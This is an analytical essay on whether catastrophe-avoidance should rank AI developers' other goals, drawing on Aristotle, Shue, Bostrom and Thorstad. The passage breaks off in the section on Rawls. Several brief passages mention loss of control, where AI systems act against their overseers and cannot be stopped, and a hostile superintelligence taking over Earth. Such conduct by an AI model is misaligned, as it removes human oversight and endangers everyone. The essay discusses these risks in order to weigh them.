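# Can one overriding safety goal rank the goals of AI developers?

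## What it means for one goal to rank others

Companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models want better models, revenue, scientific discoveries, a lead for their country, and safety. All of these goals draw on the same engineers, money and computing power. A governing goal is one that an organisation uses to decide how much its other goals count and which of them give way. In AI, the usual candidate is safety. Some people think safety should govern everything a company does, others think it should only rule certain things out, and others think it is one good among several.

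Suppose a company has enough computing power for one large project next year, and three teams want it. The first studies what happens inside trained models (interpretability), which might help engineers catch a dangerous model before its release. The second wants to build AI for medicine. The third wants to train a general model much larger than any the company has now. Each team can make an honest case that its work does good, so the managers have to decide which goal to judge the projects by.

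Compute on this scale costs enough to make such choices painful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. The Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* that the company has agreed to pay a rival developer, SpaceXAI, up to $120.5 billion for compute over terms that run into 2029, and Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expected it to need more.

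### Developers, research programmes and safety

Here, a developer is an organisation that trains the most capable AI models, which excludes companies that only build products on other people's models. A research programme is a sustained line of work with its own goal, such as interpretability, larger training runs or AI for medicine.

People use the word "safety" for very different things. Here it means a low probability that AI development causes a catastrophe, either through loss of control (AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and nobody can stop them) or through misuse that kills people on a mass scale, for instance with a biological weapon.

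Many writers use "safety" more broadly. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) count biased outputs and deceptive content among the safety risks of advanced AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stays closer to the narrow sense in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he wants mandatory testing of powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

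The narrow sense of "safety" is more useful for discussing rankings because it leaves out some of what people want from AI. A cure for a disease, for example, is a great good but may do nothing for safety, so putting safety first could mean giving up the cure. If "safety" also covered fair outputs, secure jobs, good government and everything else one might want, putting it first would exclude nothing, and the claim that safety should govern would be trivially true.

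A definition of risk can also imply a ranking of goals. Ziosi and colleagues compare two international standards. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. ISO 31000, which covers the management of organisations generally, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including opportunities. An engineer who follows only Guide 51 has no place in the risk assessment for the benefits of the medical project, whereas a manager who follows ISO 31000 can include them and is then close to trading them off against the harms.

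### What the developers say they are for

Developers publish short statements of purpose. OpenAI states its mission on its *About* page and adds commitments in its charter. Anthropic's mission is on its company page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*. Google DeepMind gives its mission in one line on a video page, *Finding humour in AI*, and describes its work at greater length on its "about" page. Mark Zuckerberg set out Meta's vision in *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025 and expanded it in a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, in August 2026. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI after SpaceX bought it in February 2026, describes itself in *Understand the Universe* and on a careers page, *Build AI that advances humanity*. The sixth developer, Safe Superintelligence, is a start-up whose home page promised a single product as of August 2025.

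In OpenAI's shorter definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is generally smarter than humans. Superintelligence is AI well beyond human ability.

| Developer | Stated purpose | Goals it also pursues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Safety research; a place at the cutting edge of AI capabilities |
| Anthropic | Responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity | Frontier research; commercial products; a "race to the top" among developers on safety |
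| Google DeepMind | "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Scientific breakthroughs; AI for Google's products |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence for everyone | Invention; American leadership in AI; new businesses and economic growth |
| SpaceXAI | AI tools that help researchers solve hard problems and develop new technologies | Commercial products; very large computing facilities |
| Safe Superintelligence | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | Advancing capabilities as fast as possible, with safety ahead |

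The middle column doesn't mention revenue, though most of these companies need a great deal of it. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The filing that reports this revenue also contains the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times. Zuckerberg's August essay of about 6,500 words never mentions advertising, as PPC Land noted in *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*, although advertising brings Meta $59.36 billion in a quarter. Safe Superintelligence, by contrast, tells recruits that its business model insulates its work from short-term commercial pressure.

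Scientific results are a serious goal for several AI developers. Google DeepMind points to AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. SpaceXAI's only stated purpose is scientific discovery, and neither of its two pages mentions safety. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs OpenAI's business, has committed an initial $25 billion to two programmes, one to cure diseases and one to reduce the risks of AI and spread its benefits. The two programmes more or less share a single budget, so someone has to decide how much each receives.

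Zuckerberg ranks national advantage above safety. He thinks falling behind in AI would "almost certainly" be a larger and longer-lasting security problem for the United States than any specific problem in AI's development.

### Four forms a ranking can take

"Safety comes first" can mean at least four things. The following example shows how they differ, using invented numbers because nobody has measured such quantities. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and let K be the value of the future, in arbitrary units, if the world does avoid it. Suppose a developer is considering three programmes, and that P is 0.90 and K is 100 if it runs none of them. Programme A, interpretability, raises P to 0.905 and doesn't change K. Programme B, medical AI, raises K to 102 and doesn't change P. Programme C, a much larger model, lowers P to 0.89 but raises K to 110, because more capable AI makes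 a good future richer.

A developer whose only goal is safety compares options only by P, so it ranks A first and C last. It has no preference between B and idle chips, because a cure for a disease does not change the chance of catastrophe.

Lexical priority ranks options by the first goal and uses later goals only to break ties. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters match. The developer again starts with P, so A wins and C loses. B and the baseline tie on P, but K now breaks the tie in favour of B.

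A limit is a level of risk that the developer may not exceed. The developer can pursue its other goals freely within that limit. If P must be at least 0.90, the developer cannot choose C, however rich the future it could lead to. A limit does not rank the options that remain, so the developer needs a second rule. If that rule is to choose the option with the highest product of P and K, B (91.8) ranks ahead of A (90.5) and the baseline (90).

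Weighing means trading goals against each other at some rate, so that enough of one makes up for a loss in another. The simplest version multiplies P by K and has no limit. This product is the expected value of the future if a catastrophe counts as zero. Programme C has the highest score, 97.9.

| Option | P | K | P × K | Sole aim | Lexical priority | Limit (P at least 0.90) | Weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
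| Baseline | 0.90 | 100 | 90 | 2nd equal | 3rd | 3rd | 4th |
| A, interpretability | 0.905 | 100 | 90.5 | 1st | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B, medical AI | 0.90 | 102 | 91.8 | 2nd equal | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |
| C, larger model | 0.89 | 110 | 97.9 | 4th | 4th | Out | 1st |

So the same facts give four rankings and three different winners. Two managers could agree on every figure in the table, both sincerely call themselves "safety first", and fund different teams. No one can use the slogan to allocate the compute until the managers say which form of it they mean.

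### How far each form depends on its details

In practice, sole aim and lexical priority would nearly always give the same ranking, because lexical priority lets other goals count only when two probabilities are exactly equal, which hardly ever happens. If B lowered P by one part in a million, a developer with lexical priority would rank B below doing nothing, no matter what it cured.

The natural repair, treating small differences in safety as ties, can make the developer's preferences circular. Suppose the developer regards two options as equally safe when their P differs by no more than 0.01. Then C ties with B on safety and is better on K, so the developer prefers C to B. For the same reason, it prefers B to A. But A is safer than C by 0.015, which is more than the margin, so the developer prefers A to C and has no best option. Anyone who wants safety to come first "except for trivial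 differences" has to avoid this cycle.

With a limit, the choice depends almost entirely on where the limit is set. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.89 makes C permissible and, by the second rule, the best choice, so the limit no longer affects the decision. Raising it to 0.91 rules out all four options, including leaving the chips idle. That may be the right judgment of a dangerous situation, but it doesn't help a manager who must still choose one of them.

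Despite its reputation, weighing is lax only at some rates of exchange between safety and K. With the numbers above, C's gain in K makes up for its lost point of safety once K exceeds about 101.1, which is a low threshold. That result assumes that a catastrophe is worth zero. If it is worth minus 800 on the same scale, the expected values are 14.5 for A, 11.8 for B, 10 for the baseline and 9.9 for C, the same order that lexical priority gave. A person who weighs can therefore be as strict as anyone if catastrophe is bad enough or if programmes like C can add only a little to K. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this general kind of reasoning to reach his rule of thumb, Maxipok (maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe).

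A strict weigher will take the risk if the gain in K is large enough, whereas a believer in lexical priority will refuse it however large the gain.

### Which form do the developers have in mind?

AI developers' published statements are mostly too vague to show how they rank their goals. Anthropic is a good example because it has published so much. It calls itself "a safety-first company", which sounds like lexical priority. It also wants its decisions to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", which requires weighing goals against each other. When goals compete, it makes its mission the "final arbiter", but that mission is the long-term benefit of humanity, which includes both P and K. A manager at Anthropic could use these statements to defend any of the three programmes.

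The October filing also gives mixed evidence of the company's priorities. It warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But Mowshowitz reads it as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He takes the core of its business plan to be recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which would make something like programme C central. A prospectus is a weak guide to priorities, though, because companies write one to sell shares and avoid lawsuits, and both motives affect what they stress.

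OpenAI's charter lists both safety research and technical leadership as priorities without generally ranking one above the other. It does name one case in which leadership gives way. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and concern for safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. As a statement of priorities, this commitment is unusually useful because it specifies what gives way and when, whether or not it is binding.

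Safe Superintelligence is not a pure case of the sole aim, although it looks like one. Its single goal is to build a safe superintelligence, whereas a developer that cared only about P might well prefer that nobody build a superintelligence at all. Its working rule is to advance capabilities as fast as possible while safety "always remains ahead", which makes safety a limit on the pursuit of speed. The frontier safety frameworks that several developers publish also treat safety as a limit, because they tie dangerous levels of capability to required safeguards.

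Zuckerberg weighs safety against at least one other goal, national advantage. He warns that delaying the release of American models by even a month could put the country's lead at risk. But he allows that if American companies get more than a few months ahead, taking more time over new risks may lead to safer solutions. The delay he would accept for safety thus depends on the size of the lead.

Amodei's essay is about regulation, not allocating compute, but it suggests that the safety goal could take different forms for different programmes, which the invented example leaves out. For AI models themselves, he wants a limit, with government able to block a release that presents "unacceptable risks". For the things AI will speed up, above all medicine, he worries more that regulators will hold back progress than that they will miss dangers. On that view, programme C must stay within a limit,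 while programme B should be regulated more lightly.

### Correctness, application and authority

Three questions tend to run together in arguments about whether safety should govern.

One question is whether a given ranking is correct. This would remain open even if everybody knew P and K exactly. The managers who agreed on the whole table but backed different teams disagreed about what matters and how much, and no further research on AI would settle that disagreement.

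Another question is whether anyone can apply the ranking. Programme A beat programme B on safety by half a percentage point. If the estimates could be wrong by two points in either direction, that order means very little. Programmes also have side effects that are easy to miss. Amodei suggests that faster biomedical progress may strengthen defences against biological attack. If that raised the P of programme B, medical AI, from 0.90 to 0.906, it would rank above interpretability under all four forms, including sole aim. Applying a limit takes less information than applying the other forms if every option is far from the limit, but just as much if options are close to it.

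Another question is who may impose a ranking. A developer that picks C accepts an extra percentage point of catastrophe on behalf of everyone alive, nearly all of whom have no say in the company. If it picks A, it binds only itself, and a competitor can still run C on its own chips. Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed, and he is giving Meta's board the power to approve the company's safety criteria for releases. Amodei wants governments to be able to stop a release.

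Answering one of these questions does not commit anyone to an answer to the others. For example, someone may believe that weighing is the correct way to compare research programmes but doubt that any company can be trusted to weigh honestly when its own revenue is part of K. That person may therefore want governments to enforce a plain limit, which an outsider has a better chance of checking.

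## The case for one governing goal

The oldest argument for a governing goal starts from the fact that people do most things for the sake of something else. If there is one thing they do all the rest for, that goal should determine how much of the rest they do. Aristotle opened the *Nicomachean Ethics*, his fourth-century BC work on how to live, with a version of this argument. He gave politics much the same governing role that some people now want to give AI safety.

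### Aristotle's master arts

Aristotle starts by observing that every craft and inquiry seems to aim at some good, and that these goods differ. Medicine aims at health, boat building at a boat, military command at victory, and household management at wealth.

Some crafts serve others. Bridle-makers make bridles so that people can ride, and soldiers ride so that their general can win. Aristotle infers that the end of the ruling craft is "more choiceworthy" than the ends of the crafts below it, because people pursue the lower ends for the sake of the higher one. The rider judges whether a bridle is any good, and a bridle that no horse will tolerate is a failure even if it is beautiful.

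Aristotle thinks people must want at least one thing for its own sake, because if they chose everything for the sake of something else, their desire would be "empty and futile". If they want one end for its own sake and everything else because of it, that end would be the best good. Knowing what it is would help them live well, as a target helps an archer.

Aristotle then says that political science is the discipline in charge of this end. It determines which sciences a city should study, who should learn them, and to what extent. Even prestigious disciplines such as generalship, household management and rhetoric are subordinate to it, and its end includes theirs.

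A board that decided which AI research programmes go ahead, and how far, would have the role Aristotle gives the politician over generalship and rhetoric. His argument for a governing goal fits some of those programmes well. An engineer usually builds an interpretability tool so that somebody can catch a dangerous model in time, so the tool serves safety as a bridle serves riding. If the tool turns out to be useless for that, its elegance is a poor reason to keep funding it.

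### Do all chains of purposes end in the same place?

Even if every chain of purposes ends somewhere, it doesn't follow that they all end in the same place. Every father has a child, but there is no child that every father has. Logicians call the mistake a quantifier shift, because it swaps the order of "every" and "some":

- For every action, there is some end for whose sake people do it.
- There is some end for whose sake people do every action.

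A company with one team working for safety, one for health and one for profit makes the first sentence true and the second false.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe accused Aristotle of this mistake in *Intention* (1957), and Peter Geach did the same in *History of a Fallacy* (1958). Anscombe made the more modest claim that if people act intentionally at all, at least some of their reasons must form chains.

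Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, defends Aristotle against the charge of fallacy. Much depends on whether Aristotle infers the single end or only supposes it. The disputed sentence begins with "suppose" or "if", depending on the translation. If Aristotle means only that a single end of this kind would be the best good, he commits no fallacy. *Revisiting the Boy-and-Girl Fallacy at Nicomachean Ethics I 2* (2021) defends him on different grounds, relying on the wording of one manuscript. A few chapters later in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle also says that if there are several ends, the good will be these ends. This supports the defence, because he would hardly have written it if he thought he had already proved that there was only one.

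The defence is plausible, but it does not establish a governing goal for AI. It saves the argument by making it conditional, so anyone who wants such a goal still has to show that AI research has a single end and that this end is safety.

### Two kinds of final end

Philosophers also disagree about what a single final end would be. In 1965, W. F. R. Hardie, an Oxford scholar of Aristotle, gave the two options their usual names. A dominant end is one good that outranks the others (John Rawls later wrote that subordinating all one's aims to such an end strikes us as mad). An inclusive end is a whole life or state of affairs, with many goods as its parts. Hardie thought Aristotle mostly had a dominant end in mind, philosophical contemplation, and only occasionally glimpsed the idea of an inclusive one.

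J. L. Ackrill replied in 1974 that the end in Book I is inclusive. He pointed out that people can do one thing for the sake of another without the first being just a means to the second. A golfer putts for the sake of playing golf, and may play golf for the sake of a good holiday, but putting is part of playing golf, and playing golf is part of the holiday.

Both sides can quote the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle says that if several ends are complete, meaning roughly that people want them for themselves, the best good is "the most complete end of these", which seems to mean a single end that ranks above the others. But he also says that happiness is not one good among many, because if it were, adding even the smallest extra good would improve on it. That is hard to square with a dominant end such as contemplation, since adding a good dinner to any amount of contemplation would still be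 a gain.

Safety could rank developers' other goals, as its advocates want, only if it were a dominant end. If the final end is inclusive, safety is one part of it, alongside health, knowledge and whatever else belongs in a good future, and an inclusive end doesn't determine how its parts rank. Similarly, someone who knows that golf and swimming both belong in a good holiday still doesn't know which to choose on a given day.

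### What medical AI is for

A bigger problem with the argument from purpose is that people build AI for medicine so that fewer people fall ill, not to be safe from AI. The medical team's ultimate purpose is health, which was Aristotle's first example of an end, or the happiness that health makes possible.

If AI were guaranteed never to cause a catastrophe, most of the interpretability team would lose the main reason for their work, but the medical team would carry on as before. So the argument ranks safety above interpretability, a ranking few people doubted, but doesn't rank safety against medicine.

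Medicine may also serve safety indirectly, through the defences against biological attack that Amodei has in mind. But Aristotle allows that people choose some things, such as honour and pleasure, both for themselves and for the sake of something else. A cure for a common disease clearly belongs in that group. Only part of its value comes from its usefulness for biodefence, and for most diseases that part is small.

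Aristotle's own test makes it hard to rank safety first. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in the chapter on Plato's theory of the good, he separates goods that people pursue in their own right from those that produce or preserve such goods, or prevent their opposites. He counts the second group as good only because of the first. A low probability of catastrophe is clearly a preserving good, since people want to avoid a catastrophe because of the lives and projects it would destroy. Judged by its purpose alone, safety therefore ranks below the things it protects. Generalship is the closest thing to safety on Aristotle's list, because an ancient city with bad generals might cease to exist, and he places it under politics.

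Aristotle's politician controls crafts that have purposes of their own. A city may limit how many people train as orators even though oratory is not a branch of defence. A safety goal could govern medical AI in the same way if something other than medical AI's purpose justified that control.

### Safety as a precondition

The obvious argument for one overriding safety goal is that people must be alive to benefit from anything else AI developers achieve, such as a cure for a disease. Henry Shue, an American political philosopher, gave the best-known argument of this form in *Basic Rights* (1980). He calls a right basic if people need it to enjoy any other right, and he thinks physical security qualifies. For example, citizens don't enjoy freedom of assembly if thugs can beat up anyone who comes to a meeting, even if their government promises that freedom.

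Shue ranks rights on this basis. A society may sacrifice other rights if it must to secure a basic one, but it may not sacrifice a basic right to provide the others, because they depend on it. Shue therefore puts security first, though he accepts that education may be far richer and more distinctively human than merely never being attacked.

Shue was writing about what governments owe to individuals, not about human extinction, but his reasoning carries over easily. A developer that risks everyone's survival to get a cure also risks the cure, because medical research, like the company's revenue and the country's lead, would be worth nothing after a sufficiently bad catastrophe. This fills the gap that Aristotle's argument left, since it doesn't require medical researchers to be working for the sake of safety.

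Even if people need something for everything else, it doesn't follow that a little more of it is worth more than a little more of anything else. Everybody needs water to stay alive, yet a farmer with a full well won't give up her dinner for another bucket. The argument for security as a precondition was about having no security at all, so it doesn't settle the choice developers face, which is always between slightly more safety and slightly more of something else.

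The product P × K from the earlier example, where P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K is the value of the future without one, makes this precise. Safety is a precondition in this formula, since the product is zero when P is zero. But safety has no priority at the margin, because raising P by one per cent of its current level increases the product by the same amount as raising K by one per cent. If P is 0.90, a programme that adds 0.9 percentage points of safety is worth exactly as much as one that makes a surviving world one per cent better.

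Other goods are preconditions too. Shue gives subsistence (food, shelter, clean air and water, some basic health care) the same status as security because it is also needed for everything else. If that were enough to outrank everything else, security and subsistence would each outrank the other. Medicine has a similar claim, since a patient with a fatal disease needs treatment before she can have any other good. She may reasonably ask why her survival can wait.

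Shue's own demand is more moderate than the slogan. He asks society to protect people against standard threats to a reasonable degree, but doesn't ask it to keep increasing security indefinitely. On this reading, the precondition argument supports a minimum level of safety but has little bearing on a developer already above it.

Supporters of strict priority have a good reply, which is that delay differs from loss. If a developer puts off its medical work for five years, the people who fall ill in that time suffer, and some die, but the cure still arrives. A catastrophe would take away that cure and all later ones. This asymmetry suggests making AI safe first and then collecting the benefits. But to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk justifies, we also need to know how much is at stake.

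### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) puts numbers on the argument from stakes, starting with the lives lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has something like 10¹³ stars. He supposes that an advanced civilisation could use the energy of each star to run computers at 10⁴² operations per second, and that 10¹⁷ operations per second are enough to simulate a human brain. Together, these figures give room for about 10³⁸ human lives per century, so each second of delay in settling these stars loses roughly 10²⁹ lives. Readers who don't think simulated people count can use his lower estimate of ten billion biological humans per star, which still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second.

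If one second is worth that much, a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should apparently build everything as fast as possible.

Bostrom instead concludes that reducing existential risk is "priority number one, two, three and four" for the utilitarian. He reasons that the stars will last for billions of years, whereas anything people do now might speed up or delay their settlement by years or decades. Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years and each year in it is worth about the same. A delay of ten million years then loses one per cent of the total, which is as much as we gain by raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point. Since the real timescale is several billion years, he says that a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

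At that rate, it hardly matters whether a developer gives safety lexical priority or weighs it against other goals. Bringing all the benefits of advanced technology forward by twenty years would justify adding only about two millionths of a percentage point of existential risk. A developer who weighed the goals and accepted this figure would turn down almost any medical programme that made AI even slightly more dangerous, not because safety is special but because the added risk would outweigh the benefits.

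The bargain depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Bostrom says his conclusion needs a view on which more good lives make the world better and it matters little or not at all when those lives occur, though both conditions can be relaxed somewhat. He then considers a "person-affecting" utilitarian, who cares mainly about people who are alive now or will exist anyway. If none of these people will live to see the stars settled, extinction would deprive each member of the world's population (six billion in 2003) of about 40 years of life. That is terrible, but comparable with poverty and disease. If some of them might live that long because technology halts ageing, then speed matters as much as safety, since people who die before then would get none of the benefits.

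On this second view, avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk is worth roughly one year of delay, or slightly more, instead of ten million years. A little under 1% of the people now alive die each year. If the technology will save everyone still living when it comes, each year of delay means losing that share of the present population, and each percentage point of extinction risk means losing 1% of it in expectation. How long the saved people go on to live doesn't affect the rate, because it multiplies both losses equally.

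Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still differ by a factor of millions over how long to wait for safety. Choosing between their rates requires a position in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy concerned with whether creating happy people is good in itself. Developers rarely state their position, but one whose stated purpose is to benefit the people alive today has good reason to hurry more than Bostrom's utilitarian.

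### From Maxipok to an order of research

In his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom turned the argument into Maxipok, his rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. He meant it for people who want to do good impartially.

Bostrom called Maxipok at best a rule of thumb, useful for setting priorities. He denied that it held absolutely, since there are clearly other moral ends than preventing existential catastrophe. In a remark quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), he also said that the underlying concept is most helpful when the likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and becomes less useful the more they shade into one another. People who cite Maxipok as proof that safety must govern everything are claiming more for it than Bostrom did.

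Maxipok's scope also differs somewhat from that of AI safety. Humanity would probably recover from an AI-assisted attack that killed fifty million people, so Maxipok gives preventing such a catastrophe no special priority beyond its effect on humanity's long-run prospects. Maxipok also covers every existential risk, including asteroids and nuclear war. If advanced AI would help against those, delaying it would increase the risk from them. The philosopher Toby Ord puts all natural existential risk at about one in ten thousand per century, so waiting ten years for protection from it would add only around a thousandth of a percentage point of risk. Human-made dangers could be a stronger reason to hurry.

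Ranking research programmes by Maxipok also requires the idea that most writers now call differential technology development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. Bostrom proposed it in 2002 and developed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He assumed that as long as research continues at all, people will eventually develop nearly every important technology that is possible. If so, they can rarely stop a dangerous technology for good, but they can still influence the order in which technologies arrive.

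To see how this ranks research, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dangerous AI capability will arrive in ten years and an effective safeguard against it in thirteen. In each of the three years between, the chance of an existential catastrophe is two per cent.

| What the research does | Years without a safeguard | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves both dates alone | 3 | 5.9% |
| Brings the safeguard forward a year | 2 | 4.0% |
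| Delays the danger by a year | 2 | 4.0% |
| Brings both forward a year | 3 | 5.9% |
| Brings only the danger forward a year | 4 | 7.8% |

A single safety goal ranks projects only by how they change the gap between the arrival of the danger and the arrival of the safeguard. Interpretability research ranks at the top if it brings the safeguard closer. Medical AI that moves neither date ranks in the middle, level with general research that speeds up both equally. A larger model that mostly hastens the danger ranks at the bottom, although it would move up if engineers needed it to build the safeguard. Delaying the danger counts as much as speeding up the safeguard, so a decision not to do something can be ranked alongside research programmes.

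The ranking stops applying once the safeguard is due before the danger. Bringing the safeguard forward by another year then achieves nothing, and the developer may as well spend the money on medicine. A person who weighs many goals can use differential technology development just as well as someone who accepts Maxipok.

### Thorstad's reply

The argument from stakes assumes a world that survives AI will have an enormous future. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this in *High risk, low reward*, using a model from Ord. He accepts his opponents' ethics, including the value of future people, but disputes their calculations.

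Let each century of human life be worth v, and let the risk of extinction be r in every century. The chance of surviving this century is (1 − r), the chance of surviving the next one as well is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20 per cent, the future probably won't last long, so all of it is worth only four centuries, compared with nearly a thousand centuries if r is 0.1 per cent.

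Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. What the survivors get is this century plus the expected future after it, which comes to v + v(1 − r)/r, or simply v/r. The gain is the one multiplied by the other:

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

Because r cancels, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it from 20 per cent to 10 is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving it from 2 per cent to 1. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future being protected is shorter. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only v, one extra century.

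Some readers will prefer to count in percentage points, as Bostrom did. By that measure, the higher the risk, the less a one-point reduction is worth. Removing one point is worth 0.01 × v/r, which at a risk of 20 per cent is a twentieth of a century's value, or five years' worth. Bostrom's argument made it worth ten million years' value.

The value of reducing existential risk this century depends on the risk in later centuries. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives, and multiplied them by the small change in probability. But humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to reach that total.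 To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. Many people who make this sort of argument put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent.

Other dangers matter for the same reason. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimate that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would cost at most $5 per year of life saved, on the most favourable of their three models. When Thorstad keeps their other numbers but adds a total existential risk of 20 per cent per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. The same applies to AI safety, since saving the world from AI is worth less if something else is about to destroy it.

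*High risk, low reward* also considers the possibility that later centuries will be better than this one. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, and the risk per century, r, is 20 per cent, a ten per cent cut in this century's risk is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of the number, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. The value becomes astronomical only when r is small. At r = 0.2 per cent, with quadratic growth, a ten per cent cut is worth almost 50,000 centuries. Reducing risk in every future century doesn't produce astronomical value at r = 20 per cent either, as a ten per cent cut in all of them is worth five ninths of a century.

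Safety is still important. A tenth of a century of human life is ten years of everything that eight billion people do and enjoy, and there can't be many research programmes that offer more. But other good things can match that value, so on Thorstad's model safety has to compete with them.

### High risk now, low risk later

The best answer to Thorstad is that the risk r won't stay the same. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" between acquiring the power to destroy itself and learning to control that power. If the risk is high for a few centuries and then becomes very low, surviving those centuries is worth a great deal.

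*High risk, low reward* works this case out as well. Let the dangerous period last N centuries at risk r, and let the risk afterwards be some much smaller s. The future after the dangerous period is worth v(1 − s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f now gains

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The first part cannot exceed v, so any very large gain must come from the second, which is the improved chance of reaching the safe period multiplied by the value of that period. The next table gives the value, in centuries, of a ten per cent cut in this century's risk when r is 20 per cent.

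| Risk per century afterwards | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period must be short and the later risk must be very low. Thorstad compares two people. One faces a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, with a long and happy life to follow, and should put everything into surviving. The other faces the same daily odds for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy themselves.

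*High risk, low reward* examines three reasons to expect the risk to fall and finds them all too weak. Humanity might grow wiser, but the trends that people point to are modest. For example, uniting the world's largest countries would multiply the number of people each government acts for by about twenty at most, a far smaller change than the drop in risk that the argument requires. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but hardly against a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth.

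The most serious reason is economic. In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled a society that spends more on safety as it gets richer, because further consumption adds less to its welfare and it has more to lose. Under some conditions, the risk rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas the people who worry most about extinction blame new technology. He adds that safety research can be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect one towards it, and Ord thinks developing such systems would be a mistake for that reason. It is also not obvious that societies will pay enough for protection when each country would prefer the others to pay.

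In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the reason for expecting the risk to fall that matters most for AI developers. AI itself might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the remaining risks. Many people who give AI safety top priority expect one dangerous transition, perhaps within decades, after which very capable systems would help to guard against pandemics, wars and later AI systems. If the dangerous period lasts one century and the risk afterwards is 0.01 per cent, a ten per cent cut is worth about 200 centuries under the formula.

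For this answer to work, the single entity would have to keep the risk down for thousands of years without going wrong itself, and nobody has shown that anything could. The answer also makes advanced AI both the source of danger and the way out of it, so a developer who relies on this answer can't treat all capability research as a threat to safety.

Even a very large future wouldn't put safety above everything. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving this century from 80 to 82 per cent, an improvement of one part in forty. Making every century from now on better by one part in forty would be worth the same, however large the future is, because its size multiplies both benefits. A large future does favour safety over benefits that fade or would have arrived later anyway. Medical AI mostly offers the second kind, since other researchers would probably find the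 same cures in time. But MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that permanent changes to laws or institutions that nobody would otherwise have made can rival the reduction of existential risk.

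## Safety as a limit on other goals

A developer can reject a project as unsafe without making safety the purpose of every project. Drivers treat speed limits the same way, as a restriction on how they travel rather than the reason for the trip. A developer that treats safety as a limit only has to decide how much risk is too much. It doesn't have to claim that medical AI is for the sake of safety, or that the future is astronomically large.

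### A first principle that people can satisfy

The political philosopher John Rawls explained in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) why strict priority suits some principles and not others. His theory had more than one principle of justice, and he didn't want people to balance them by intuition in every case, so in section 8 he proposed a lexical order. Under this order, a society fully satisfies the first principle before it turns to the second.

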